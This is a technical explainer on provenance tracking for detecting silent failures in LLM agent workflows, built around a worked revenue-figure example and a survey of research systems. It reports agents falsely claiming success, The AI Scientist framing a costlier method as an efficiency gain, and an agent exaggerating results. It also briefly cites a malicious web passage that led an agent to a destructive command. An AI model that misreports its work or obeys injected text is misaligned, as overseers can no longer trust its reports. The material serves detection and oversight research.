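# Detecting silent failures in agentic workflows through provenance tracking

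## Silent failures, provenance records and integrity checks

Provenance tracking means recording what inputs and process produced a piece of data, and who was responsible. Data engineers use these records to find the source of errors in tables and reports. Researchers now apply the same methods to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in many steps. An agent can return a wrong result without any error message, and other agents, databases and people then rely on that result.

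An agentic workflow is a multi-step task in which one or more AI models decide what to do next, call tools such as a web search or a database query, and pass results on. Its path depends on what the models produce along the way, whereas a programmer fixes the path of a conventional workflow in advance. Errors can spread when one agent's output becomes another's input, and *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) gives this risk as the reason for extending provenance records to AI agents.

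A language model by itself only generates text. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that assembles its input, runs its tool calls and stores its output. Google Cloud's *What is an agent harness?* explains that when an agent looks something up, the harness executes the tool and returns the result to the model. Because every tool call passes through the harness, the harness can log what happened independently of what the model later writes about it.

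### A wrong revenue figure

Suppose a company runs four agents after closing its annual accounts. Agent A reads the revenue figure from a table in a PDF of the accounts. Agent B converts the figure from euros to dollars, and agent C writes the result to a row in the company database. Agent D uses that row to draft a memo to the board. A dashboard reads the same row the next morning.

The table in the PDF has two columns, €50 million for this year and €40 million for last year, and agent A takes the figure from the wrong column. B multiplies €40 million by an exchange rate of 1.10 and gets $44 million instead of $55 million. C stores $44 million, D puts it in the memo, and the dashboard displays it. Every tool call succeeds, and nothing fails because the figure is a positive number, in the right currency and of a believable size.

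This is a silent failure, meaning a wrong, missing or invented result that raises no error and automated monitoring reports as normal. Some researchers use a narrower definition that covers only tool outputs. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) defines the failure as a well-formed tool response with status code 200 (the web's code for a successful request) and a wrong number. *RITE* (2026), an evaluation of e-commerce agents, likewise covers tool outputs that fit the expected format but are wrong, and excludes failures that arise only in the agent's own reasoning or memory. Under that definition, agent A's mistake counts if the PDF reader returned the wrong column, but not if it returned the whole table and the model picked the wrong column. The board gets the same wrong memo in both cases, which is a good reason to prefer the wider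 definition.

Agent A's mistake is a wrong value, but a workflow can also fail by omission. A might skip the row for one subsidiary, or the workflow might not run at all. Omissions can be harder to spot because there may be nothing to inspect. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a job that its developers had tested and deployed but that never ran and so wrote no log. The last step, adding the job to the scheduler, depended on someone remembering to do it.

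An invented success is an agent's claim to have done something it has not done. For example, C might report that it wrote the row when the database contains no such row. In a flight-booking example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the agent may say it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports results on AppWorld, a suite of tasks in personal apps where the state of a database determines whether the agent succeeded. Among agent designs that explicitly signal completion, false reports of success made up 75.8% of failures. This is a share of failures, not of all tasks, so it does not give the overall rate at which agents invent successes.

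A stale input is one that used to be correct. B might apply last month's exchange rate, or D might draft the memo from a copy of the row that it saved before somebody corrected the original. The mistake isn't visible in the old copy alone, so someone has to compare its date or version with the current one.

### Gray failure

Engineers of large cloud systems knew a version of this problem before language models came into use. In 2017, Peng Huang and colleagues named it gray failure, in which users have problems while the failure detector shows the system as healthy. *Capturing and Enhancing In Situ System Observability for Failure Detection* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2018) describes a case in ZooKeeper, a service that other programs use to coordinate their work. ZooKeeper's lead server exchanges heartbeats with the others, short messages that confirm that a server is running. In one installation,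 a brief network problem and a software defect together stopped clients from writing data to the cluster, while the servers kept exchanging heartbeats as usual.

The programs that depended on ZooKeeper did detect a problem, because their requests timed out. Huang and colleagues built Panorama to monitor components through the errors seen by whatever makes requests to them. It adds code to each component to report errors it meets when dealing with other components. Previously, the component would have retried or written the error to its own log.

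The monitoring in the revenue example also misses the harm, because it checks whether calls succeed and not what they return. Panorama's remedy is harder to apply here. ZooKeeper's clients got time-outs that they could report, but agent B gets a usable number, and no component downstream of agent A encounters an error.

### From logs to provenance graphs

With no error to follow, an investigator has to trace the figure itself, and the usual software records differ in how far they allow this. A log is a series of timestamped messages. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, warns that log messages do not necessarily belong to any particular request and usually lack context, such as where in the program a call came from. The log of the revenue run might contain "PDF opened" and "row written", each with a time.

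A trace records everything that happened in response to one request. It consists of spans, each describing a single operation, and every span except the first links to a parent span. People who work on AI agents often use "trace" to mean the full transcript of a run, and Anthropic includes outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results in it. A trace of the revenue run would show A, B, C and D finishing normally one after another. Its parent links would show how the operations nest, but not which data went into which result. The dashboard reads the database the next morning as part of a separate request, so that read appears in a different trace.

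Lineage shows which artifacts came from which others. An artifact is any stored result that a later step can use, such as a table, file, message or database row. OpenLineage, an open standard for lineage records, describes datasets, jobs and individual runs of jobs. By default, it treats everything a job read as a source of everything the job wrote. In *Toward More Precise Lineage*, Obuchowski, Moravec and colleagues point out that if a job copies two tables, each to its own destination, the record implies four links, two of them false. They propose an extension that lets a job state each link individually.

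Provenance is broader than lineage. It covers an artifact's inputs, the process that made it and the party responsible. A provenance graph stores these as nodes (artifacts, steps, agents) joined by links of different types. The types matter because a link can mean several things. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, separates influence from support because a tool output can influence an agent's decision without justifying it.

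### The W3C PROV model

*PROV-DM* (2013), a data model from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), is a widely used vocabulary for provenance graphs. It has three classes. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a database row. An activity takes place over a period of time and acts on entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and may be a person, an organisation or a piece of software, so the word is broader than in "AI agent". In PROV terms, agent B is an agent and each conversion it carries out is an activity.

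Four relations do most of the work:

- **used** links an activity to an entity that it began to use. B's conversion used the €40 million figure.
- **wasGeneratedBy** links an entity to the activity that produced it. The $44 million figure wasGeneratedBy the conversion.
- **wasInformedBy** links an activity to an earlier one whose output it used, without naming that output. C's writing step wasInformedBy B's conversion.
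- **wasAttributedTo** links an entity to a responsible agent. The memo wasAttributedTo agent D.

PROV's relation names are in the past tense because the model describes what has already happened, and the arrows in a PROV diagram point from later things to earlier ones. Another relation, wasDerivedFrom, connects one entity directly to another and corresponds to lineage. An activity can use an entity without its output being derived from that entity. In W3C's example, a painter mixes a colour but never puts it on the canvas, so the activity of painting used that paint but the picture does not derive from it.

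The revenue run gives the following graph, with one activity in each row.

| Activity | Used | Generated | Attributed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the accounts | PDF | €40 million figure | Agent A |
| Converting | €40 million figure, exchange rate | $44 million figure | Agent B |
| Writing | $44 million figure | Database row | Agent C |
| Drafting | Database row | Board memo | Agent D |
| Refreshing | Database row | Dashboard chart | Dashboard software |

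Two queries make the graph useful. A backward trace lists everything that an artifact depended on. For the memo, that includes the database row, the two figures, the exchange rate and the PDF. A forward trace lists everything that depended on an artifact. For the €40 million figure, that includes the $44 million figure, the row, the memo and the chart. (Here "trace" means a query on the graph, not a record of one request.) The forward trace gives the company its list of things to correct, including the chart, which no agent in the workflow made.

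W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) gives an invented example of the same kind. A blogger named Betty sees what looks like an error in a newspaper's chart of crime statistics. She traces the chart's provenance back to the step that grouped the data by region, finds nothing wrong there, then checks the underlying government dataset, where one postal area is missing. She used the graph to find the source of the error, but only after she had looked at the chart and doubted it. In the revenue example, the graph would have exactly the same shape if agent A had read the right column, and only the values in it would differ.

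PROV helps with stale inputs because each version of a changing thing can be its own entity. After the government agency corrects its dataset, Betty can see from the record that the new chart derives from the second version. If agent D had drafted the memo from an old copy of the row, a graph with versions would link the memo to the old version.

### Unaltered records and correct results

An integrity check is an automatic test of whether a record is unaltered or whether a result satisfies a stated rule. People easily confuse the two. Software usually tests for alteration with a hash, a short string calculated from a file's contents so that practically any change to the file produces a different string. The harness stores the hash when it saves the artifact, and anyone can recompute it later and compare. In the revenue example, this test passes at every step. The database, for instance, still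 contains the $44 million that C wrote to it.

Wang and colleagues therefore treat protection against modification as an attribute of a record, separate from the relations the record contains. They found that this protection is seldom reported for the systems they surveyed.

To test whether the content is right, the harness needs an invariant, which is a property that every correct result must have. A violation proves an error, but a wrong result can still pass, so detection depends on which invariants somebody thought to check. One possible invariant is that the regional figures in the revenue column must add up to the total, but last year's column satisfies that too. Another is that the dollar figure must equal the euro figure times the exchange rate, and $44 million passes. A rule that the column heading must match the year of the accounts would catch agent A's error, provided that the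 harness recorded which column A used. PROV can store this detail because a "used" link can carry extra attributes, but the harness cannot apply the rule if the record contains only the name of the PDF.

A receipt combines the two kinds of protection. It is a record of a tool call, made by the harness and protected against alteration, that someone can compare with an agent's statements. If C claimed to have written a row and had not, the missing receipt would show that the claim was false. A receipt for opening the PDF would not reveal A's mistake, because A did open the PDF.

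### Detection latency, overhead and coverage

Detection latency is the time from when a failure occurs to when someone or something recognises it. Suppose agent A misreads the table at nine on Monday morning, D sends the memo that afternoon, and a board member who remembers the real figure objects at nine on Thursday morning. The latency is 72 hours. A rule that tests the column heading before C writes to the database would cut it to seconds, and the wrong figure would reach nobody. A comparison with the accounts at midnight on Monday would have a latency of 15 hours, which is in time for the dashboard but after D has sent the memo.

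Latency is separate from repair time. In W3C's crime-statistics case, the faulty chart dates from 2 March 2012 and the corrected one from 1 April, but correcting the data took 30 hours. Nearly all of the month passed before anyone started the repair.

Overhead is the extra time, computation, storage, model calls and human attention that recording and checking require. Comparing a column heading with a year adds almost no overhead. Having a second model reread the PDF adds a model call to every run, and having an accountant reread it takes some minutes of their time. False alarms also add overhead, since somebody has to look into each one.

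Coverage is the share of failures a method can detect, or the share of operations it can test, and the two can differ widely. The heading rule tests one of the five activities in the revenue workflow, or 20% of operations. Its share of failures is harder to establish because nobody can count failures that no one has noticed. Fault injection avoids this problem by planting known errors in a workflow to see what they change and what detects them. If an engineer plants 20 errors, five of each of the four forms, and the heading rule catches only the five wrong values, it covers 25% of the planted failures.

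A low latency means little without coverage, because latency is measured only for the failures a method catches. Huang and colleagues report that Panorama detected all 15 gray failures in their test, each in under seven seconds, and slowed the systems by less than 3%. The existing detectors caught one, in 86 seconds. The researchers had reproduced the 15 from real failures, so the perfect score does not measure the share of gray failures that Panorama would catch in everyday operation.

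## Theory: what a provenance graph can and cannot reveal

### Where-, why- and how-provenance

A database query follows fixed rules, so anyone who has the query and the tables can work out which source rows produced each result. *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguished why-provenance, the source data that influenced whether a result exists, from where-provenance, the location from which the query copied a value. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) added how-provenance, which also records how the source rows combined.

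Suppose the company in the revenue example has two subsidiaries, whose revenues for the year add up to the €50 million in the accounts. A table lists each subsidiary's revenue in millions.

| Row | Subsidiary | Currency | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | North | euro | 30 |
| r₂ | South | euro | 20 |

A query that lists every currency in the table returns a single result, "euro". Its where-provenance is the currency cell in both rows. Either row alone would produce this result, so the why-provenance is two separate sets, {r₁} and {r₂}. The how-provenance is r₁ + r₂, where the plus sign means that the rows are alternatives.

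Another query matches the North row with the South row and returns the currency they share. The answer is again "euro" and comes from the same two rows, but now it needs both of them. Its why-provenance is the single set {r₁, r₂}, and its how-provenance is r₁ × r₂. A plain list of contributing rows would be the same for this query and the currency list.

If somebody finds that r₁ is false and deletes it, the formulas show which answer survives, so neither query has to be run again. Replacing r₁ with 0 turns r₁ + r₂ into r₂, so the currency list still contains "euro". The same replacement turns r₁ × r₂ into 0, so the match disappears.

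Where-provenance is less stable. Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009) point out in *Provenance in Databases* that it can change when a programmer rewrites a query without changing its answer. In the match, the source of "euro" is the North cell if the query selects North's currency and the South cell if it selects South's.

Where-provenance traces a value to the cell it was copied from, so a revenue total computed from several cells has none. *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen, 2011) instead represents the sum as a formula. If North contributes 30 and South 20, the formula is r₁ ⊗ 30 + r₂ ⊗ 20, where ⊗ attaches a row's label to the number in that row. Setting both labels to 1 gives 50. Changing only r₂ to 0 gives 30, the total if a workflow skipped South, and changing only r₁ to 2 gives 80, the total if it loaded North twice. The formula for a 20-row table has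 20 terms, while storing a separate total for every combination of missing rows would require more than a million totals.

### Tracing the revenue error

Similar reasoning works in the revenue workflow, with whole artifacts in place of rows. An investigator traces back from the memo, looking for a step with correct inputs and a wrong output. The PDF is correct but €40 million isn't this year's revenue, so the error entered when agent A read the PDF.

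The forward trace should start from the incorrect €40 million figure, not from the PDF. If A also correctly took the number of employees from the PDF, a trace from the PDF would flag everything that used that number as well.

At each stage the investigator has to judge whether an artifact is right, and the graph only shows where to look next. *Provenance as Dependency Analysis* (Cheney, Ahmed and Acar, 2007) gives an example in which a query averages the molecular weights of the proteins in each chemical reaction, and one average comes out at −338.2. A reader can recognize the error because a weight cannot be negative, then use the dependency record to trace it to a protein with a weight of −700 in the source table.

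Cheney, Ahmed and Acar define part of an output as dependent on part of an input if changing the input may change the output. In the protein example, the average therefore doesn't depend on the proteins' names, but it does depend on their identification codes, because a different code could bring a different protein into the calculation. They also prove that no algorithm can always find the smallest correct set of dependencies, even for database queries. Their own techniques may include unnecessary links to avoid leaving out a real one.

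### Language models as black boxes

Workflow provenance was already imprecise before language models. *Putting Lipstick on Pig* (Amsterdamer, Davidson and colleagues, 2012) describes the usual approach as treating each step as a black box, which is also OpenLineage's default. In the paper's example, car dealers bid for a customer's order. A record made this way contains the bids, but it cannot show whether a Honda on a dealer's lot affected the sale of a Volkswagen. The paper's system, Lipstick, recovers such details for steps written in a query language with known rules. The calculation that sets a dealer's price is custom code outside that language, so Lipstick has to link every input to every output there.

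A model call is like the custom code, except that there is no code to read. Suppose agent D writes a new memo with the database row, last year's memo and an email from the finance director in its context, the text that the model receives. D may have taken only the layout from last year's memo, or it may have copied a number. To avoid missing a dependency, a graph has to link the new memo to all three sources. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a security system that works this way, giving a model's response the labels of every message and tool description in its input. The paper calls this sound but possibly too conservative.

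In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how many of these links are false. They took prompt templates from 2,103 groups of related open-source repositories, had a language model fill in plausible values, and ran the prompts on four models. Other models then judged which values the output reflected. Between 12% and 14% of the values did not reach the output, so most links in a coarse graph of a single call would be real.

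One way to find the false links is to delete an input and see whether the output becomes less likely. This fails when the context repeats the same content, as it often does when an agent restates a tool's result in its own messages. Xu and colleagues added two extra copies of a value to each prompt and tested whether deletion could tell the original from an unrelated passage. Deletion scored between 54 and 69 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

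Xu and colleagues' own tool, Sightline, scored at least 99 on this test. It analyses the language model's attention, the mechanism by which the model draws on earlier text. Xu and colleagues proved that, in a standard transformer, a small change to an input can affect the output only through attention. Because a model can also attend to text it does not use, they trained Sightline on labelled examples to separate the two cases. When set to miss about 1% of true links, it removed between 44% and 66% of the false ones and took 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call. Sightline requires access to a model's internals, but for a closed model it can use an open model's internals instead, with about the same accuracy.

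A graph can also contain a link to something the model never received. Sehgal and Panahandeh (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, studied an agent that diagnoses faults from Linux kernel records. The harness cut 3,827 of 11,189 tool results before they reached the model, although no prompt used more than 5.75% of the available space. When they replayed a trace from a production system, the cut removed all 128 records that contained evidence of the fault. A log of the tool's full output would make it look as though the agent had seen them. The harness can avoid this by storing a separate artifact that contains the text it put in the prompt.

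### Dependency explosion

False links add work when someone has to clean up after an error. Suppose a company's agents produce 200 artifacts a day, and someone discovers an error five days after it occurred, leaving 1,000 artifacts that could be affected. If 100 truly depend on the error and a forward trace on the coarse graph returns 800, including all 100, only one flagged artifact in eight is contaminated. At ten minutes each, checking the 800 takes 133 hours. An exact graph would return only the 100, which would take 17 hours to check.

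These numbers are only illustrative, and they look pessimistic next to Xu and colleagues' finding that about 87% of inputs reached the output. Even at that rate, a long path probably contains a false link. If an artifact lies 15 model calls downstream of the error on a single path, and each link has an independent 87% chance of being real, the chance that all of them are real is 0.87¹⁵, or about one in eight. Real graphs often have several paths between two artifacts, which makes a true connection more likely. But the 87% rate may be too high for agents, because a programmer chose each input in the templates for a purpose, whereas an agent's context may be full of leftovers from earlier work.

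Missed links accumulate in the same way. If a pruning tool misses 1% of true links at each call, about 14% of 15-step paths will lose at least one link. If each of the 100 contaminated artifacts is connected by only one such path, about 14 of them could drop out of the trace. A company that wants to withdraw every wrong figure may prefer the longer list.

Security investigators call the excess of links dependency explosion, or dependence explosion. *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020), a survey paper, notes that a node with m inputs and n outputs can have m × n flows of information. According to *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025), the resulting graphs can have more than a million links, while technical managers in one survey wanted no more than about 10 to 100.

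*High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (Lee, Zhang and Xu, 2013) describes a case in which a user kept an email program and the Firefox browser open for 29 minutes, read 14 emails and clicked a link in one of them that installed a malicious program. The administrator traced the program back to Firefox, but the graph showed 225 network connections for Firefox, any of which could have been the source. Choosing the connection closest in time to the download would have led to Google.

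BEEP addresses this by dividing a running program into units, each of which handles one request, email or page. It finds these units by detecting the main loop that repeats for each new input, and it also records when one unit passes data to another. This reduced the graph from 354 links to 23 and kept the path back to the phishing email. Programs ran less than 1.4% slower, and the logs grew by about 12%. An older method that split the execution at each network read reduced the graph to 145 links but lost the path to the email, so a graph's size alone does not show how good it is.

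Taint analysis is more exact because it follows individual pieces of data inside a program, but the 2020 survey reports that it slows programs by a factor of two to ten, or more. It also requires instructions that an analyst can follow, and a model call does not provide them.

BEEP's approach carries over to agents more easily. If an agent processes 200 documents in one long conversation, each result may depend on every document up to that point, which gives 20,100 possible links. If the harness starts a fresh context for each document and the agent has no shared memory, there are only 200. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* also mentions a method by Siddiqui and colleagues for removing links after the fact. The method identifies the messages that influenced a response, then regenerates the response from those messages alone. The new response cannot depend on the messages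 left out, so removing their links doesn't rely on a guess about what the model ignored.

### Influence and truth

Even with no false links, the graph of agent A's run has the same shape as the graph of a correct run. Any test that uses only the graph must return the same result for both, so it either misses the error or raises a false alarm on the correct run. Adding the values to the record does not solve this, since nothing in the record marks €40 million as wrong and €50 million as right. A hash that identifies the whole execution would only help prove which run produced the figure. To tell which run is correct, someone needs evidence from outside the record, such as the column headings in the PDF or a second source for the revenue.

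Wang and colleagues define separate links for use, dependence and support, and each is established differently. The harness can log that a step used an artifact. Showing that the step depended on the artifact requires working out what would have happened without it, through a rerun or some other form of analysis. One step may use ten artifacts and depend on only one. To establish support, a person or a model has to compare the artifact's content with the claim, and PROV has no relation for support. In the revenue run, the €40 million figure depends on the PDF, but the PDF contradicts the claim that the figure is this year's revenue.

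Agents can also declare links themselves, for instance by citing a source. Wang and colleagues consider these the weakest links, because a model may cite a passage it did not use.

A reviewer who sees only the same record will probably repeat the error. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in agents that write research reports. One system, The AI Scientist, was asked to reduce the computation needed to train neural networks without losing accuracy. Its method raised accuracy but used more computation, and the system still presented the result as an efficiency gain in its paper. A reviewer agent that compares the text with the reported accuracy finds them consistent. Similarly, a second agent that checks the board memo against the database row will find $44 million in both.

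Zhang (2026) notes in *Agent libOS* that even a complete record of an operation that calls an outside service does not prove that the service behaved honestly.

Network engineers Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark made a similar case in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), using the example of copying a file from one computer to another. Even if every stage is checked, data can still be corrupted between the checks, so the only full test is to compare the finished copy with the original. The paper describes a network at MIT that checked data on every hop between machines. One machine occasionally swapped two bytes while copying data internally, where there was no check. This corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old listings.

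In the revenue workflow, the hashes and success codes are like the checks on each hop, and the end-to-end check is to compare the memo's figure with the accounts. Saltzer, Reed and Clark still saw a use for the lower-level checks, because they can reduce the work of recovering from common errors. Provenance has a similar value for repair. The analogy is weaker for the end-to-end check itself, because someone who copies a file can compare the copy with the original, but nobody has a correct board memo to compare with agent D's. A reviewer can check particular figures in the memo, but would find it much harder to check whether D left out something the board needed to know.

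### Failures that lineage can expose

Agent A's error leaves the graph unchanged, but many silent failures change it. If the revenue total should include both subsidiaries and its backward trace contains only North, an input is missing. A count can catch the same omission, for example by checking that the number of rows read equals the number written plus the number rejected. A step that never ran has no node in the graph, so comparing the graph with a list of expected jobs would have revealed Wu's unscheduled job, even though it left no log to inspect.

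A provenance graph should also reveal a claim with no source, such as a figure in the memo that appears nowhere in agent D's inputs. A coarse graph hides this failure because it links the whole memo to everything in the context, so the invented figure seems to have sources. To catch it, the harness needs to record sources for each claim separately, or at least search the inputs for the figure.

To reveal stale inputs, the graph has to identify exact versions. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) considers agents that store conclusions and reuse them in later sessions. It links each conclusion to particular versions of whatever it depends on, so approval of something built on version 3 of a component does not extend to version 4. A conclusion passes only if it is right in itself and everything it depends on also passes.

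If something several links upstream fails, the text of the stored conclusion stays the same. A model given only this text will make the same decision as if nothing had happened. The paper argues that a smarter model would not help, and that giving the model more records only moves the problem to longer chains. The software has to follow the links and either change the stored conclusion or retrieve the upstream records with it. In the board memo example, the software would mark the memo as out of date as soon as somebody corrects the database row.

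All of these rules still need evidence from outside the record, because they compare the graph with an expectation that someone has to supply, such as a list of subsidiaries, a schedule or the current version number. That evidence is often much easier to get than the correct revenue, and the rules can run automatically on every workflow.

### Detection latency and damage

The damage from a silent failure depends on how quickly other work picks up the wrong result. Let r be the number of new artifacts per day that use it, L the detection latency in days, and T the time from detection until people have found and withdrawn everything affected. If agents keep working during the clean-up, the number of contaminated artifacts is

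N = r × (L + T).

In the example with 1,000 candidates, 100 artifacts are contaminated in five days, so r is 20 a day. If tracing them by hand takes two days, N reaches 140. A provenance graph that cuts the tracing to two hours lowers N to about 102. A check that catches the error within an hour, with two days of manual tracing, lowers N to about 41. With both the check and the graph, N is between two and three.

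Lineage mainly reduces T and the hours people spend checking. It reduces L only for failures that change the graph. Suppose 30% of failures do, and automatic rules catch these within an hour, while the other 70% still take five days to discover. The average latency then falls from 5 days to about 3.5. Lineage could also reduce r if the harness held back every result until someone had verified its inputs, but this would delay correct results too.

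The formula assumes that artifacts pick up the error at a constant rate. If agents also build on the contaminated artifacts, the number of contaminated artifacts can grow exponentially. If it grows from 1 to 100 in five days at a steady percentage rate, it reaches only about 40 after four. Finding the error a day earlier would then prevent about 60 contaminated artifacts, instead of the 20 it would prevent at a constant rate.

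## Working systems: how agent provenance is captured and what it costs

A company can trace an error through a provenance graph only if software has recorded the graph. Developers can add recording code to each tool, rebuild the graph from logs after a run, match finished text to its sources, or make every step declare its inputs before it starts.

### Recording tools and model calls as they run

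PROV-AGENT, the extension of PROV that Souza and colleagues designed for AI agents, relies on recording code inside the workflow. They built it on Flowcept, an open-source provenance system from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Their paper and a companion, *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025), describe how it works:

1. The developer adds a decorator to each of the agent's tools. A decorator is a one-line annotation that makes extra code run around a function. Whenever the agent calls the tool, this code records the arguments, the result and the machine that ran it, and links the call to the agent.
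2. The developer puts a wrapper around the language model. The wrapper records each prompt and response, along with the model's name, provider and settings.
3. If a tool relies on a model call, Flowcept adds a wasInformedBy link from the tool's activity to the model's.
4. Flowcept holds the records in memory and sends them in batches to a message broker, a program that passes messages from senders to subscribers. The workflow carries on without waiting.
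5. Another program collects the records from the broker, converts them to a common format based on PROV and writes them to a database.

People can then ask questions in plain language. A large workflow produces more records than a model can read at once, so Flowcept gives the model a summary of the available fields and has it write a database query. One sample record, from a chemistry workflow, contains a step's inputs and outputs, its start and end times, and the processor load. It also contains the status "FINISHED", which would be the same if the calculated energy were wrong.

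Souza and colleagues applied PROV-AGENT to a planned system for controlling a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge. As the printer adds each layer, sensors send data to a supercomputer, where a physics model predicts the effects of several settings for later layers. Another program scores the options, and an agent running GPT-4o chooses one. The agent's input also includes its previous choice, so a mistake in one layer can affect the next, and a print can have thousands of layers.

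When Souza and colleagues published the paper, the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development. They ran their queries on a workflow that imitated the real one. The queries could find everything that led to a decision, retrieve the options and the model's response for layer 2, and list the later results that a decision affected. Two of the five queries start from a decision already identified as faulty or hallucinated. They did not report how anyone would identify such a decision, or how much the recording slowed the workflow.

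Flowcept has since run in production. Rosendo, Souza and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Genesis Platform Capabilities to Accelerate Scientific Discovery in OPAL*, describe a 40-day experiment on how nickel affected 360 pennycress plants. Cameras photographed the plants, a supercomputer measured them, and an agent answered the biologists' questions. Flowcept recorded every agent decision, model exchange and computing job, and added less than 1% to the running time.

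A real silent failure occurred during this experiment. On 3 May, a biologist asked the agent for plants whose leaf area had dropped by more than 30% during the day. It found five and suggested that the watering had failed. Technicians watered the plants, and by late the next morning four had recovered. The failure was detected using the biologist's rule about leaf area, without the provenance graph. Before the agent system, results arrived only after an experiment had ended, so hourly analysis cut the detection time from weeks to hours.

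In another exchange, the agent listed the five plants with the largest leaves. It described the first, at 110 mm², as "well above the control plants", but the two untreated control plants in the same list measured 108 and 107 mm². Flowcept can show which images and software produced those measurements, but not that the agent exaggerated the difference. Rosendo and colleagues offer a further check, in which a model compares a report with its provenance record, but they warn that a model reviewing its own output has well-known blind spots.

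### Rebuilding a graph from logs

Many agents already keep logs, so a developer may prefer not to change every tool. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTrails*, describe a prototype that builds a provenance graph from an existing log. It lists the tool calls in order and extracts identifiers from each response, such as file names, web addresses and storage keys. It links output eⱼ of call j to a later call i when

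K(eⱼ) ∩ refs(cᵢ) ≠ ∅ and j < i,

where K(eⱼ) is the set of identifiers for that output and refs(cᵢ) is the set of identifiers in the later call's arguments. In other words, the two calls must share at least one identifier, and no call can depend on a later one.

Suppose agent A saves the revenue figure in revenue.json and agent B opens that file. The file name gives an exact link between them. If B receives only the number 40, the evidence is weaker because the same number could come from somewhere else. AgentTrails stores such matches as candidate links, along with shared column names and search terms. A language model then suggests corrections to the graph, and the software rejects any that refer to missing items or break the time order. Investigators can distinguish between exact links, candidates, and links the model edited.

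It isn't yet clear how accurate these graphs are. Wu and colleagues have labelled 234 links by hand in 10 logs and call their first results promising, but they have not published accuracy figures.

AgentTrails can also combine the graphs of several runs. In a demonstration on gene data, the run with the highest benchmark score of the three took a direct path, and the other two included detours. Without the scores, a reader couldn't tell whether an unusual branch was a mistake or a better solution. If agent A chose the wrong column in every run, the combined graph would show that choice as the normal path.

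### Matching text to its sources

*LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) presents a program from Lenovo that runs beside an agent and looks for the source of each sentence, since a link between a document and a whole memo does not show which sentences came from that document. Unlike Sightline, the program works without access to any model's internals.

For each output sentence, LMLineage uses embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of words) to find the passage in each input document that is closest in meaning. It then compares the whole sentence with each of these passages and chooses the document with the highest similarity. If the chosen document is an original source with a similarity of 0.72, LMLineage attributes 72% of the sentence to that source and the remaining 28% to the model's own knowledge.

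Choosing one stretch per document avoids a bias toward long documents. A web page may contain thousands of sentences and the user's request only two or three, so if a program compares the output with every sentence separately, the web page is more likely to match by accident.

Hou and colleagues built a benchmark of 71 sentences from Chinese-language answers to ten questions, and used a language model to help label the sources. They had three other models answer the same questions and scored LMLineage against the original labels. It correctly identified whether the source was the user's request, the web or the model's own knowledge for 66% to 79% of sentences, depending on the model. Comparing every sentence separately was right for 41% to 57%. In longer sessions assembled from the same questions, LMLineage's accuracy was 55% to 63%. The benchmark is small, and it is hard to know how well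 labels for one model's sentences fit another's.

LMLineage's confidence percentages are also a poor guide to whether it has picked the right source. Hou and colleagues found a calibration error of about 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that stated confidence matches actual accuracy.

LMLineage might reveal an invented claim if nothing in the inputs resembles it. It would be less useful for catching agent A's error, because a sentence that gives this year's revenue as €40 million closely resembles the correct row in the accounts. Hou and colleagues tested how often the program found the right source, not how many false statements it exposed. In their example of an incident, somebody who already knows that something went wrong selects a sentence that led to a destructive command, and LMLineage traces that sentence to a malicious passage on a web page.

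### Declaring dependencies in advance

In *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, Rosen and Rosen (2026) propose defining the graph before the run, a method they call execution lineage. Each step may read only its declared inputs, and it publishes one stored result for later steps. The model writes the content but cannot add steps. This removes some of the freedom that makes a workflow agentic, and Rosen and Rosen accept that ordinary agents may suit open-ended exploration better. Both work for ThruWire, a company in this business.

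The software calculates an identity for each step v:

kᵥ = h(σᵥ, xᵥ, {kᵤ : u ∈ pred(v)}).

Here h is a hash function, σᵥ is the step's specification, xᵥ is a hash of its inputs, and the last term is the set of identities of the steps immediately before it. If the step's identity matches one from an earlier run, the software reuses the stored result; otherwise it runs the step again.

Suppose somebody corrects the exchange rate in the revenue workflow. This changes the input hash for agent B's conversion, and therefore B's identity. C's identity includes B's, and D's includes C's, so the software reruns all three steps. It reuses A's result because A's identity hasn't changed. This prevents B from using a stale rate, as long as the developer declared the rate as an input. If B instead fetches the rate from a website during the step, a new rate changes B's identity only if the harness includes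 the fetched value in the hash.

The formula doesn't include the step's own output. Agent A's identity depends on its specification and the PDF, so it is the same whether A returns €40 million or €50 million. If A picks the wrong column once, the software will keep reusing the wrong figure until somebody changes the specification or the PDF. An ordinary agent that reads the PDF again might get it right.

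Rosen and Rosen tested execution lineage on a memo about whether a health system should offer more remote appointments. They compared it with two ordinary agents, which updated the memo from its previous version and the current source material. One of these agents also received a description of what had changed. All three approaches used GPT-5.2, with three runs each.

In one experiment, the researchers changed some staff recruitment material that had no bearing on the memo. Execution lineage left the memo unchanged in all three runs, while both ordinary agents rewrote it every time. The agent without the description added irrelevant recruitment material in two runs, and the agent with the description did so in all three. Execution lineage used 382 input tokens (the word fragments that models process), compared with about 11,700 for the others, and took 8 seconds, compared with 34 and 55.

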